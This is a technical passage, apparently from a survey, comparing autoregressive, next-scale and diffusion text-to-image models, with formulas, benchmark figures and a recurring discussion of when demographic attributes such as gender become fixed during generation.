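Diffusion models then got most of the attention until 2024, when several groups returned to the token-by-token approach with the architectures and training methods of large language models. LlamaGen uses the design of Meta's Llama language models. Its text-to-image version has about 0.8 billion parameters and processes prompts with T5, a pretrained text encoder. Emu3 has 8 billion parameters, uses only next-token prediction and relies on scale. Lumina-mGPT started from the weights of Chameleon, a Meta model that handles mixed text and images.

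In *Lumina-mGPT 2.0*, Xin, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained a model from random weights instead of starting with another model's. It comes in two sizes, 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, and uses a single vocabulary of 171,385 tokens for text and images. They trained it on 50 million images at 256 pixels a side, then 19 million at 512 and 8 million at 768, selecting the images more strictly at each stage. Training took four to five weeks on 64 A100 processors.

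Because the model generates an image row by row, it can also edit pictures in a simple way. The program places the original in the top half of a tall image, and the model generates the edited version below it, using the original as context.

Xin and colleagues count "bias reduction" among the benefits of training from scratch, because the model cannot inherit biases from earlier weights. They test image quality, prompt matching and control over the output, but not who appears in the pictures. Lumina-mGPT 2.0 has no pretrained text encoder, and its loss counts only the image tokens, so the network can learn what "engineer" means only from its training images and their captions. Comparing it with a model that has a pretrained encoder but the same training data could help show how much the encoder contributes to stereotyping.

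That comparison would be unreliable if OpenAI's GPT-4o first rewrote the prompt, an optional step that adds detail wherever a request is vague. In an example from Xin and colleagues, "a photo of a bench and a sports ball" becomes a weathered wooden bench at sunset with a worn leather soccer ball. Rewriting "a photo of an engineer" in the same way could specify the engineer's gender before the image model starts.

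### Unified models and Janus-Pro

A unified multimodal model uses one transformer to interpret and generate pictures, but the two tasks need different information. Answering a question about a photograph depends on what the objects are, while generating one depends on texture and exact position. *Janus* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses two image encoders. SigLIP, a network trained to match images with text, encodes pictures for interpretation. LlamaGen's tokeniser, which has 16,384 codebook entries and downsamples by a factor of 16, supplies the tokens for generation. Small adaptor networks convert the output of both encoders into the language model's input format, and a separate output layer predicts image tokens. A picture of 384 by 384 pixels takes 576 tokens.

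Janus started from a DeepSeek language model with 1.3 billion parameters. The first stage of training updated the adaptors and the image output layer while the language model stayed fixed. The second stage also updated the language model, using a mixture of 20% image-interpretation data, 30% plain text and 50% image-generation data. The third stage added instructions and dialogue. Janus-Pro keeps this design but uses more data and adds a version with 7 billion parameters. Both models start with whatever associations the language model has learned from text, and the same weights later produce the image tokens.

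### Predicting whole grids

The VAR model, from 2024, replaced next-token prediction with next-scale prediction. Its generator predicts the tokeniser's m grids, R₁ to Rₘ, one whole grid at a time, from the coarsest to the finest. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FasterVAR*, write the factorisation as

p(R₁, …, Rₘ) = p(R₁) × p(R₂ | R₁) × … × p(Rₘ | R₁, …, Rₘ₋₁)

In a text-to-image version, the prompt determines the probabilities for the first grid and influences those for the later ones. To produce the picture, the program enlarges every grid to the final size, adds them up and passes the sum to the decoder. Training also uses teacher forcing. As *CSD-VAR* (2025) explains, the network receives the true coarser grids, and the loss is the sum of the cross-entropy at every scale.

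Despite its extra tokens, VAR needs far fewer passes through the network. It generates a 512 by 512 picture in ten passes, while a next-token model with a 32 by 32 grid needs 1,024. But because VAR samples all the tokens in a grid at once, it can't base one token on another in the same grid. Neighbouring tokens may therefore be inconsistent unless the coarser grids have already determined what belongs there.

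Infinity, released in versions with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters, brought this method to high-resolution text-to-image generation. It predicts the individual bits of each token instead of choosing from an enormous list of codebook entries. *Kingfisher* (2026) notes that Infinity also has a self-correction mechanism. Training includes coarse grids with deliberate errors, so the model learns to compensate for them at finer scales.

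Researchers were still using Infinity as a leading open example of next-scale prediction in October 2026. *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* (Jiang, Liu et al., 2026) tested it alongside Tencent's HunyuanImage-3.0 and InfinityStar, a video model related to Infinity. The paper classes all three as next-scale models, but HunyuanImage-3.0 appears to combine a language model with diffusion, so the results for Infinity are the safer guide to next-scale prediction.

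### Errors, cost and remedies

A next-token model cannot change a token once it has sampled it, so a bad token stays in the picture and every later token has to fit around it. If each token had a 0.1% chance of being visibly wrong, independently of the others, a picture of 1,024 tokens would contain at least one such error 64% of the time, and a picture of 9,216 tokens would almost always contain one.

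In practice, one error makes the next more likely. Feng, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *SCAN* that a network trained only on true earlier tokens has to continue from its own imperfect ones when it generates, a mismatch known as exposure bias. They add that VAR's finer grids can supply detail but cannot repair a flaw in the coarse structure. Infinity's self-correction is meant to reduce this problem, but it cannot go back and redraw a coarse grid.

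Jiang and colleagues report that concept-removal methods designed for diffusion models failed on next-scale models, because small early errors grew at each scale until the images collapsed. Methods for reducing bias in diffusion models might therefore also need changes before they work on next-scale models.

Feng and colleagues use the same transformer to generate an image and to correct it. Once the image is complete, the transformer gives each token a quality score. The program then redraws the lowest-scoring tokens and keeps a replacement only if it scores higher. To train the scoring, they mixed real tokens with random or misplaced ones and with the model's own wrong predictions. Thirty rounds of correction improved the FID from 2.52 to 2.10 but increased the time per image from 2.37 to 3.56 seconds. The model generated these images from ImageNet's category labels, not from written prompts.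 In a text-to-image model, the scoring might also mark an unusual but correct combination, such as a woman in a welding mask, as a mistake, so the method would need a test for bias before anyone relied on it.

Generating several pictures and keeping the best is simpler but multiplies the computation needed. With GPT-4o rewriting the prompts, Lumina-mGPT 2.0 scored 0.73 out of 1 on GenEval, a test of whether pictures match their prompts. Choosing the best of 16 pictures raised the score to 0.80. Xin and colleagues chose the best picture using networks that score prompt match, attractiveness and likely human preference, any of which could favour one demographic group.

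Computation rises quickly with resolution. With a fixed downsampling factor, doubling the width and height of a picture gives four times as many tokens and about sixteen times as many comparisons between them. At 768 by 768 pixels with 8 times downsampling, Lumina-mGPT 2.0 generates 9,216 tokens, which takes several minutes without acceleration. Storing the weights as 4-bit integers cut the time by 48%. Xin and colleagues then added speculative Jacobi decoding, which predicts many upcoming tokens at once, keeps those that pass a probability test and redraws the others, bringing the total reduction to 72%.

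Most of the computation in next-scale models goes into the largest grids. Li and colleagues found that the prompt has little effect on Infinity's output at that stage. Leaving it out of the last few scales made generation about 1.5 times faster. Also compressing the network's internal features made it as much as 3.4 times faster, with a loss of 0.01 on GenEval.

### When gender and age could be settled

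A model that generates a portrait row by row draws the background above the head first, then the hair, then the eyes and the rest of the face. Long hair or a hard hat could determine the person's apparent gender before the model draws the face. A next-scale model works on the whole figure at each resolution, so it would determine apparent gender in a coarse grid rather than in a particular row.

Generating tokens in order does not by itself change how often each group appears. Before the first token, the probability that the finished picture will show a man equals the share of pictures that show men. After the last token, it is 0 or 1. Averaged over many pictures, it equals that share at every step. But if gender depends on a few early tokens, a small distortion in their probabilities can shift the share, because later tokens follow the early choice instead of correcting it. In the four-token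 example, a program that always took the most likely first token would give every engineer short hair on the left side, instead of 80% of them.

*Blink of an eye* (2025) offers a general theory of such moments, which it calls critical windows. These are short stretches of generation in which a feature of the final output becomes fixed. The theory covers both autoregressive and diffusion models, but it does not locate the window for a person's gender in any particular image model.

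Experiments on next-scale models mostly suggest that the coarse grids have the most influence on an image's layout and objects. *Inference-Time Scaling for Visual AutoRegressive modeling by Searching Representative Samples* (2026) reports a test on VAR that changed the random numbers at one scale at a time. Changing them at the second of ten scales altered the layout substantially, changing them at the third had a noticeably smaller effect, and changing them at later scales mostly affected texture. *Kingfisher* reports that the early scales in Infinity largely determine an object's identity, shape and colour.

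Li and colleagues measured how well Infinity's images matched the prompt as the grids grew larger. The match improved steeply until about the 16 by 16 grid, then levelled off, though the largest grid is 64 by 64. Removing the prompt before the 20 by 20 grid made the match much worse. Removing it before the 40 by 40 grid still degraded fine details such as an earring, so the model may determine gendered accessories later than the person wearing them.

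Jiang and colleagues provide more direct causal evidence. They compared prompts such as "The Batman walking in a snowy forest" with the same prompts about "a person", and located the layers, scales and positions where the name had the most influence. The most influential positions tended to begin at coarse scales. Replacing the name with the neutral wording at only the top 5% of positions was enough to suppress a concept. The same kind of replacement cut nudity detections in Infinity's images from 211 to 55, but also reduced image quality. Their ten categories include celebrities but not gender or age.

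When a scale-wise model settles the content of an image depends partly on the tokeniser. *Rethinking Training Dynamics in Scale-wise Autoregressive Generation* (2025) reports that the coarse grids contain little recognisable structure when the tokeniser makes them by shrinking the latent, while shrinking the image itself puts most of the content into the earliest scales. *Towards Better & Faster Autoregressive Image Generation* (2025) measured entropy, the uncertainty in each draw, in a scale-wise model. It was lower on average at early scales, and from scale 8 to scale 12 it was highest on the main subject. Entropy doesn't measure how much a choice affects the image, so important choices about a person may come late, but this result doesn't establish that they do. For example, a draw that gives a man 90% of the time has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, while a choice among 16 equally likely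 skin textures has 4 bits.

No published study appears to have measured at which token or scale a person's gender or age becomes fixed. Liu and colleagues came closest by comparing a unified model's image tokens for a neutral prompt with its tokens for prompts that named a demographic group. The neutral tokens were most similar to those for the majority group, so the bias toward that group was present before the decoder produced any pixels, but the comparison does not show when it arose.

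Researchers could test this directly without any new training. They could stop a model after a certain number of tokens or grids, let it finish the same picture 100 times with different random numbers, and count how many versions show a man. Repeating this from many starting pictures and at many stopping points would show when the counts move towards 0 or 100. The results might differ for gender and age, since hair and body shape are visible in a coarse grid but wrinkles are not.

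## How diffusion models generate an image

A diffusion model revises the whole image at every step instead of adding one piece at a time. To teach it how, the training program adds random noise to an image and trains a neural network to predict that noise from the noisy image.

Shirvani traces the idea to a 2015 paper by Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, whose models produced worse pictures than the best methods of the time. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) closed that gap with a simpler training method. Later text-to-image models built on this method.

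### Adding noise and removing it

The noisy version of an image at step t is

x_t = √ᾱ_t × x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) × ε

Here x₀ is the clean image and ε is noise, with a separate random draw from a bell curve for each number in the image. The value ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t rises, so the image fades while the noise grows. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, and the clean image's weight at the last step was about 0.006. The formula gives the noisy image at any step directly, so training doesn't have to compute the earlier steps.

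For each training example, the program picks a random step and random noise, and the network ε_θ predicts the noise. The loss is the average squared error:

L = average of ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

In a text-to-image model, the network also receives the prompt. The simple loss gives nearly clean images less weight than the exact probability calculation would, so training focuses on the harder task of denoising very noisy images. On a standard set of small photographs, Ho and colleagues obtained an FID of 3.17 with the simple loss and 13.51 with the exact one.

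Take a single number from an image, with a clean value of 1. Suppose that both weights are 0.707, as they are at about step 260 in the original schedule, and that the noise is 0.2. The noisy value is then 0.707 × 1 + 0.707 × 0.2 = 0.848. If the network predicts noise of 0.25, its loss for this number is (0.2 − 0.25)², or 0.0025. Solving the noising formula for the clean value gives the network's estimate:

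x̂₀ = (0.848 − 0.707 × 0.25) / 0.707 = 0.95

A program could stop there and use the estimate as the picture, but estimates made from heavy noise are blurry. The program therefore takes a small step towards a slightly less noisy image and runs the network again:

x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) × [x_t − (1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t) × ε_θ(x_t, t)] + σ_t z

In this formula, α_t equals ᾱ_t / ᾱ_{t−1}, z is fresh noise, and σ_t sets the strength of that noise. In the example, the step shifts the value by less than 0.001 and adds noise with a spread of about 0.07. Producing a picture takes many such steps.

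### From predicted noise to probability

A model trained this way also learns a probability distribution, although it outputs predicted noise rather than a probability for each token. Adding noise spreads each training image into a cloud of noisy versions. These clouds overlap, so a given noisy image could have come from many training images. Probability rises fastest in the direction of the clean images most likely to have produced the noisy one. The predicted noise points in the opposite direction, so subtracting it moves the image towards higher probability.

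For a perfectly trained network, the gradient of log p(x_t) is exactly −ε_θ(x_t, t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t). If 1 were the only possible clean value in the example, the gradient at 0.848 would be −0.2/0.707, or −0.28, which points down towards the centre of the distribution at 0.707. Because of the logarithm, the gradient measures change relative to the local probability, so it remains useful where that probability is tiny. Without the fresh noise added at each step, the process would simply climb to the most probable image, and every engineer would look alike.

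Suppose that 80% of the engineers in the training data have short hair (+1) and 20% have long hair (−1). Pure noise contains no information about the hair, so the estimate with the lowest squared error is the average, 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, which matches neither kind of hair. As the noise falls, random differences bring the value closer to one side, and the estimate moves towards +1 or −1. With a perfect network and small enough steps, 80% of the pictures would show short hair. Like next-token training, diffusion training therefore optimizes the model to match the proportions in the data, so any amplification must come from prediction errors or the way a program generates the pictures.

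Ho and colleagues point out that if the forward process hid one pixel at a time instead of adding noise to all of them, training the diffusion model would amount to training an autoregressive model. They interpret ordinary diffusion as a kind of autoregressive generation in which each step supplies a little information about the whole image.

### Latent diffusion

Most text-to-image diffusion models run this process on the autoencoder's latents. Training the version by Rombach and colleagues takes four steps.

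1. The encoder compresses a training image into a latent, z₀.
2. The program chooses a random noise level and adds that much noise to get z_t.
3. A text encoder turns the caption into a list of vectors, and the denoiser predicts the noise from z_t, the noise level and these vectors.
4. The program compares the prediction with the actual noise and adjusts the denoiser.

When a user enters a prompt, the program has no image to encode, so it starts from a random latent. It denoises that latent repeatedly, and the decoder then turns the result into pixels in a single pass.

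The prompt enters through cross-attention, a calculation that lets each position in the latent draw on each piece of the text:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) × V

Each latent position has a query (a row of Q), each text vector has a key (a row of K) and a value (a row of V), and d is the length of a key. The program compares a position's query with all the keys, and the softmax function turns the results into weights that add up to 1. The position then receives the weighted average of the values. For "a photo of an engineer", the positions that become the head, the clothes and the background can all draw on the vector for "engineer" at every step, so whatever the model has learned to associate with that word can influence the whole picture at once.

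### From pixel models to transformers

OpenAI's GLIDE, from 2021, was an early diffusion model that generated images from written captions. The GLIDE paper compared two ways to make an image match its caption more closely, one using CLIP's scores and one that needs no second network. The second worked better and became standard. DALL-E 2 followed in 2022 with an intermediate stage. One model turned the caption into a CLIP image embedding, a list of numbers that summarises what an image shows, and a diffusion model generated the image from that embedding. The embedding can contain information about a person's apparent gender, so DALL-E 2 could have determined the gender before generating any pixels.

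Google's Imagen dropped that stage and used T5-XXL, a large language model, to encode the prompt. Its first diffusion model generated a 64-by-64-pixel image, which two more diffusion models enlarged to 256 and then 1,024 pixels a side. According to *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022), all three models received the prompt, so unlike in Parti, it could still affect the details added during enlargement.

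Stable Diffusion 1 replaced this chain of pixel models with a single denoiser of 860 million parameters that works on latents. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) made the denoiser about three times larger, with 2.6 billion parameters, and added a second text encoder. OpenAI also switched to latent diffusion for DALL-E 3 and trained it on more accurate captions written by another model.

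Early denoisers were mostly U-Nets. A U-Net shrinks the image's features in stages to capture the overall layout, then enlarges them again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail across. Peebles and Xie replaced the U-Net with a diffusion transformer, which cuts the noisy latent into patches and treats them as a sequence. Shirvani reports that image quality improved steadily as Peebles and Xie gave the transformer more computation, which gave developers a dependable way to improve their models.

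Stable Diffusion 3, described in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024), also uses a transformer. It cuts the latent into patches of 2 by 2 positions, so a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image, downsampled by a factor of 8 along each side, becomes 4,096 patches. The model joins the text tokens and image patches into one sequence for attention but uses separate weights for each. This lets the text features change in response to the image, whereas in ordinary cross-attention the text vectors stay fixed and only the image features change.

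Autoregressive and diffusion models can thus use the same type of network. A difference in bias between Stable Diffusion 1 and an autoregressive transformer could come from the U-Net. The type of network is a less likely explanation for a difference between Stable Diffusion 3 and an autoregressive transformer, although their training data and text encoders could still differ.

### Straight paths and flow matching

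Stable Diffusion 3 also changed how the noise mixes with the image. It uses rectified flow, a form of flow matching that connects each image to its noise by a straight line:

z_t = (1 − t) × x₀ + t × ε

Here t runs from 0 for the clean latent to 1 for pure noise. The network predicts the velocity, meaning the direction and speed of travel along the line, which is ε − x₀. Its loss is the squared error:

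L = average of ‖v_θ(z_t, t) − (ε − x₀)‖²

With the same clean value of 1 and noise of 0.2, the halfway point is 0.6 and the velocity is −0.8. Generation runs backwards from noise to image, so the program subtracts the velocity multiplied by the remaining time and gets 0.6 − 0.5 × (−0.8) = 1. If the network predicted a velocity of −0.7 instead, the program would get 0.95.

A straight path needs only one step if the velocity is right. But the same noisy latent could have come from many different images, so the network learns their average velocity, and its paths curve during generation. In the hair example, a single step from pure noise would again produce 0.6, the useless average. One remedy is to generate images with the trained model, pair each with its starting noise and train again on these pairs, which tends to straighten the paths.

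Esser and colleagues compared 61 training formulas on two datasets and ranked them by image quality and how well the images matched the prompts. The straight path had an average rank of 5.67 when all noise levels were equally common in training, worse than the 2.88 for noise prediction on the older latent-diffusion schedule. Training more often on intermediate noise levels, where prediction is hardest, improved its rank to 1.54, the best of all. Its lead over the older method was larger when generating images in 5 steps than in 50.

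Simple algebra converts velocity predictions into noise predictions and back, so researchers commonly call flow-matching models diffusion models, as *ConceptAttention* (2025) does with Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. Black Forest Labs' later FLUX models also use flow matching. *FLUX.2* (2025) describes a transformer that works on latents and receives the prompt through a 24-billion-parameter vision-language model, and *FLUX 3* (2026) introduces a single model for images, video and audio.

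### Many passes and how to avoid them

A diffusion model updates the whole latent at every step, so it can adjust distant parts of a picture together. For example, it can keep revising both sides of a beard until the last step, and so avoid the half-beards that some next-token models produce. But each step requires a full pass through the network, and Ho and colleagues needed 1,000 passes per picture.

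The DDIM method can skip most of the steps, and it works with an already trained network. It estimates the clean image, then mixes this estimate with the predicted noise at a much lower noise level. In the earlier example, a jump to weights of 0.9 for the image and 0.436 for the noise gives 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.436 × 0.25 = 0.96. Shirvani reports that DDIM generates good pictures 10 to 50 times faster. In its usual form, DDIM adds no fresh noise, so all the variety comes from the starting noise. Skipping too many steps reduces quality, and Black Forest Labs shows FLUX.2 losing detail and accurate lettering as the number of steps falls from 50 to 20 and then 6.

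Reducing the number of steps much further usually requires distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce the results of a slower teacher model. In progressive distillation, the student learns to do in one step what the teacher does in two. The student then becomes the teacher for the next round, so eight rounds reduce 1,024 steps to 4. Consistency distillation instead trains the student to jump from any point on the teacher's path to its end. For 64-by-64-pixel ImageNet images, Shirvani lists a one-step FID of 15.39 for progressive distillation and 6.20 for consistency distillation. With two steps, the scores improved to 8.95 and 4.70.

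Distillation is now common in released models. The small FLUX.2 klein needs 4 steps, according to Replicate's *FLUX.2 klein 4B*, while the example code in Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 klein base 4B* runs the undistilled version for 50. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) reports that a newer model with 5.6 billion parameters takes 1.7 seconds for 50 steps on NVIDIA's GB300 processor, while its distilled version takes 0.55 seconds for 16, about a threefold reduction in both time and steps. The company's latest model takes 3 seconds to generate a one-megapixel image, according to its *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026).

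A distilled student learns from its teacher's outputs, so it can inherit the teacher's skew and add errors of its own. A good FID wouldn't rule this out, so each group's share of the generated images has to be measured separately for the teacher and the student.

### Layout first, texture last

Noise hides fine texture before it hides large shapes, so generation recovers the large shapes first. Ho and colleagues saw this when they denoised the same noisy image of a face several times. The results shared only large-scale features when the starting image was very noisy, and differed only in fine detail when it had little noise.

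Large modern models behave the same way. *Same Seed, Different Picture?* (2026) reports that a woman's pose and hat were fixed in FLUX.1-dev by a noise level of about 0.97, where 1 is pure noise. An orb in her hand appeared by about 0.9, and later steps only added detail. The study also split the starting noise into a coarse part, made of averages over 2 by 2 blocks, and a fine remainder. Replacing the fine part kept the composition in all four models tested, while replacing the coarse part produced an unrelated one. The coarse part therefore determines the composition, at least for a given prompt.

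Other studies place the change somewhat later but still near the beginning. *CAST* (2026) used CLIP to measure how well the estimated clean image matched the prompt during generation. The match rose steeply, then levelled off after about 11% of the process in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 14% in Qwen-Image-2512 and 21% in FLUX.2-dev. CLIP can miss small changes, so the image may have kept changing after that point. *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) examined the networks' internal features and found a stable layout after 20 to 30% of the process in Stable Diffusion 2 and 3.5.

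Fine detail appears late in denoising even without an autoencoder. *Just Image Transformers with Late-Stage Pixel Refinement* (2026) describes a transformer that denoises pixels directly and runs its computationally intensive detail-producing component only in the later steps.

Facial identity seems to need few steps as well. *When Few Steps Are Enough* (2026) measured how closely faces from FLUX.1-dev resembled a reference person. Similarity was 0.505 with 4 steps, 0.615 with 8 and 0.589 with 28, although sharpness kept increasing. But these figures come from runs of different lengths, so they give only indirect evidence of when a likeness forms within a run.

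*Critical windows* (2024) tested gender more directly by generating 200 portraits of laboratory technicians with Stable Diffusion 2.1, adding noise to them up to a chosen level and denoising them again. It then used CLIP to check whether the person's apparent gender had stayed the same. Gender stayed the same more than 80% of the time at noise step 80 but only about 50% of the time at step 84, which is what chance would give if men and women were equally common. Most of the information about gender therefore disappears within a narrow range of high noise as noise is added, and appears within that range during generation. The test covered only one occupation in one model and relied only on CLIP to classify gender.

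*OASIS Uncovers* (2025) tracked when stereotyped features formed as FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 generated images from prompts such as "A photo of an Iranian person". At each step, it compared the direction the latent was moving with the direction associated with a feature, such as "old" rather than "young". In one example, age and a beard formed within the first three steps and gender at the seventh. Age may have formed early because grey hair and the shape of a face are visible long before wrinkles. The test covered only four pictures, too few to establish a general order.

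If gender usually forms this early, the model's ability to revise every region does little to correct it, because later steps refine the person already present. A four-step model with evenly spaced noise levels would go from 1 to 0.75 in its first step, past the levels at which FLUX.1-dev settled the woman's pose and hat. A single prediction could then determine who appears in the picture, with few steps left to offset an error.

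## Image quality, speed and designs that combine the two

Picture quality and speed affect bias measurements as well as a model's usefulness. Classifiers misread badly drawn faces, and a slow model limits how many pictures researchers can generate. Neither autoregressive nor diffusion models had a clear lead by late 2026. Many systems combine the two designs, so either label may describe only part of how a model works.

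### What the scores measure

For a generator, FID compares real and generated pictures by the mean μ of their features in the recognition network and by the covariance Σ (how much the features vary, separately and together):

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr stands for the sum of the diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where σ is the standard deviation. If the real and generated pictures both have a mean of 5, but the real ones have a standard deviation of 2 and the generated ones have a standard deviation of 1, the FID is 1 because the generated pictures vary less than the real ones.

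FID doesn't measure how well an image matches its prompt, and it gets worse with any departure from the reference photographs, even one that people like. Podell and colleagues found that SDXL had a worse FID than Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, although people clearly preferred its pictures. Developers of text-to-image models therefore rely more on other tests.

GenEval's prompts name everyday objects, and an object detector checks whether the right ones appear in the right number, colour and position. The overall score is the average of six category scores, with a maximum of 1. GenEval checks only what the prompt specifies, so a model could get a perfect score and still draw every engineer as a man. DPG-Bench also tests whether images match their prompts, but it uses long, detailed prompts and is scored out of 100.

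Preference rankings come from showing people two pictures for the same prompt and asking which is better. Many such choices give each model a rating. On the common Elo scale, the chance that people prefer model A to model B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the ratings. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card*, OpenAI's GPT-Image 1.5 has an overall preference rating of 1,047 and Gemini 3 Pro Image has 1,021. If these ratings use the Elo scale, people would choose the OpenAI picture about 54% of the time. For visual quality alone the order is reversed, 975 against 1,043, and people would choose the Gemini picture about 60% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Flash Image leads both on both measures, with 1,073 and 1,129. Rankings like this can't settle which design is better, because the companies haven't fully described how these models work.

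### Open models in late 2026

Faisal (2026) notes in *Nvidia Releases Its First Image-Generating AI Model* that most widely used open image models are diffusion models. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Labs-Image, which Faisal describes, is autoregressive. It has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion at a time, and a separate 642-million-parameter tokeniser turns its tokens into pixels. NVIDIA published the weights in November 2026. Kowalski (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Releases Nemotron-Labs-Image Weights for Research* that the licence covers research and evaluation.

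Nemotron-Labs-Image is one component of a larger system. According to 凤凰网's *英伟达开放Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B权重，完整框架部分评测超GPT Image 2* (2026), the full system beat OpenAI's GPT Image 2 on GenEval and several other tests but trailed it on GenEval2 and Qwen-Image-Bench. These scores are for the whole system, and the image generator might score lower on its own.

NucleusAI's *Nucleus Image* describes an open diffusion transformer that activates only a fraction of its parameters. A third kind of model fills in masked tokens. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-Image* describes the leading example.

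| Model | Design | Parameters | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Labs-Image (November 2026) | autoregressive, next token | 30 billion, about 3 billion active | 86.0 on BizGenEval for the full system, against 83.2 for GPT Image 2 |
| Infinity-2B (2024) | autoregressive, next scale | 2 billion | 0.67 on GenEval, or 0.83 with search |
| Nucleus-Image | diffusion | 17 billion, about 2 billion active | equal to or above Qwen-Image and GPT Image 1 on GenEval |
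| Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-Image (July 2026) | masked tokens | – | 0.90 on GenEval, 86.9 on DPG-Bench |

Almost all of these results come from the developers, who choose their own tests and settings. The results show that each approach can produce a strong model, but the differences between rows are weak evidence about the effect of architecture.

Speed depends more on the number of passes through the network than on whether the model is autoregressive or diffusion. At 1,024 by 1,024 pixels with 16 times downsampling, a next-token model needs 4,096 passes. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos, 2025) reports that Infinity needs 13 passes and takes about 0.8 seconds on one H100 processor. In the experiments the paper compares it with, the diffusion model FLUX.1-dev used 30 passes per picture. NVIDIA's *Nemotron Labs Diffusion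 Image* reports that the masked-token model is 42.4 times as fast as Emu3.5, an autoregressive model, at the same resolution.

Commercial systems have become faster too. In March 2025, GPT-4o often took up to a minute to make a picture. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) puts the fastest low-quality setting at about six seconds. The company's users now create 4 billion images a week, so even a small skew affects a very large number of them.

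### Compositional prompts and search

*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive*, an early comparison from 2024, tested the diffusion model FLUX and the autoregressive model LlamaGen against older models on T2I-CompBench, a set of prompts that combine objects, attributes and spatial relations. A typical failure is to swap the colours when asked for a green rose and a blue tulip. LlamaGen fell short of the best diffusion models when model size and generation time were taken into account, while FLUX performed about as well as DALL-E 3.

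The title claims more than the test supports. LlamaGen is a small, plain autoregressive model whose tokeniser loses a lot of detail. Its result doesn't apply to next-scale models or to later systems built on large language models.

A year later, Riise and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion on a different question: how much a model improves when a program generates many candidates and a second network, the verifier, picks the best. They used Infinity-2B and beam search, which in their medium setting works as follows:

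1. The program keeps three partial images, each consisting of the token grids finished so far.
2. It draws five candidates for the next grid of each partial image, 15 in total.
3. It completes all 15 into full pictures, and the verifier scores them.
4. It keeps the three partial images behind the best pictures, discards the others and moves on to the next scale.

Discrete tokens suit this procedure because a sampled token never changes. The program can therefore store the transformer's calculations for a finished grid and reuse them in every picture that continues from it. Completing a candidate takes 13 passes at the first scale, 12 at the second, and so on down to one at the last, which adds up to 91 passes for one candidate at each scale. With 15 candidates per scale, the procedure takes 1,365 passes to produce 195 pictures, compared with 2,535 if each picture were generated separately.

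A diffusion model's latent keeps changing until the last step, which makes a partial result harder to judge. A search can branch from a partly denoised latent and reuse the earlier steps only if the sampler adds fresh noise, because otherwise each latent leads to only one picture. Riise and colleagues mention methods for searching during diffusion that show some promise. They didn't test a next-scale model with continuous values, so their experiment can't separate the effect of discrete tokens from that of working in 13 stages.

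The figures for FLUX.1-dev, which has 12 billion parameters, come from an earlier study of search in diffusion models. The next table gives scores on T2I-CompBench++, an extended version of the 2024 test. The experiment used 1,800 prompts. "Best of 195" means generating 195 pictures and keeping the one the verifier rates highest.

| Category | FLUX.1-dev | FLUX.1-dev with search | Infinity-2B | Infinity-2B, best of 195 | Infinity-2B, beam search |
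|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Shape | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Texture | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Spatial relations | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Counting | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Complex prompts | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Beam search raised Infinity's scores by about 0.11 on average, roughly twice the gain for FLUX, and Infinity, the smaller model, finished ahead in every category. But keeping the best of 195 separately generated Infinity pictures raised its scores by about 0.10, and that method works with any generator. The search with FLUX examined only 64 pictures. Riise and colleagues found that the best verifier score grows with the logarithm of the number of pictures, so Infinity's larger batch may account for some of the difference. Beam search clearly reduced computation, matching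 or beating separate generation in most categories with 46% fewer passes.

The results also depended on the verifier. For the Infinity figures in the table, the verifier was LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters that takes half a second per picture. With ImageReward, a network that predicts human preferences and runs about 20 times faster, beam search reached 0.30 on spatial relations, which would only tie with FLUX, and 0.62 on counting, which would be below FLUX.

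Results on DrawBench, a set of 200 prompts, are weaker evidence because the same network both guided the search and scored the pictures. Infinity's ImageReward score rose from 0.94 to 1.68 when the search used ImageReward to select pictures. When the search instead used a network that rates attractiveness, the pictures became more attractive but matched their prompts less well. GenEval provides a more independent check, and beam search raised its scores for counting from 0.60 to 0.85 and for position from 0.25 to 0.51.

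Like CLIP's selection of DALL-E's samples, search could change who appears in the pictures. Beam search may carry a greater risk, because it uses the verifier 13 times and keeps only three partial images after each scale. If the verifier gives slightly higher scores to images of male engineers, the program could discard every candidate that shows a woman before it has completed more than a few scales.

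### Masked-token models

A masked-token model uses a codebook, as most autoregressive models do, but fills in the grid in no fixed order. It starts with every position masked. The transformer predicts all the tokens at once, the program keeps the ones with the highest probability and masks the rest again, and the cycle repeats until no masks remain. Training hides a random set M of tokens in each image and minimises

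L = −Σ log pθ(zᵢ | visible tokens, y), summed over all positions i in M

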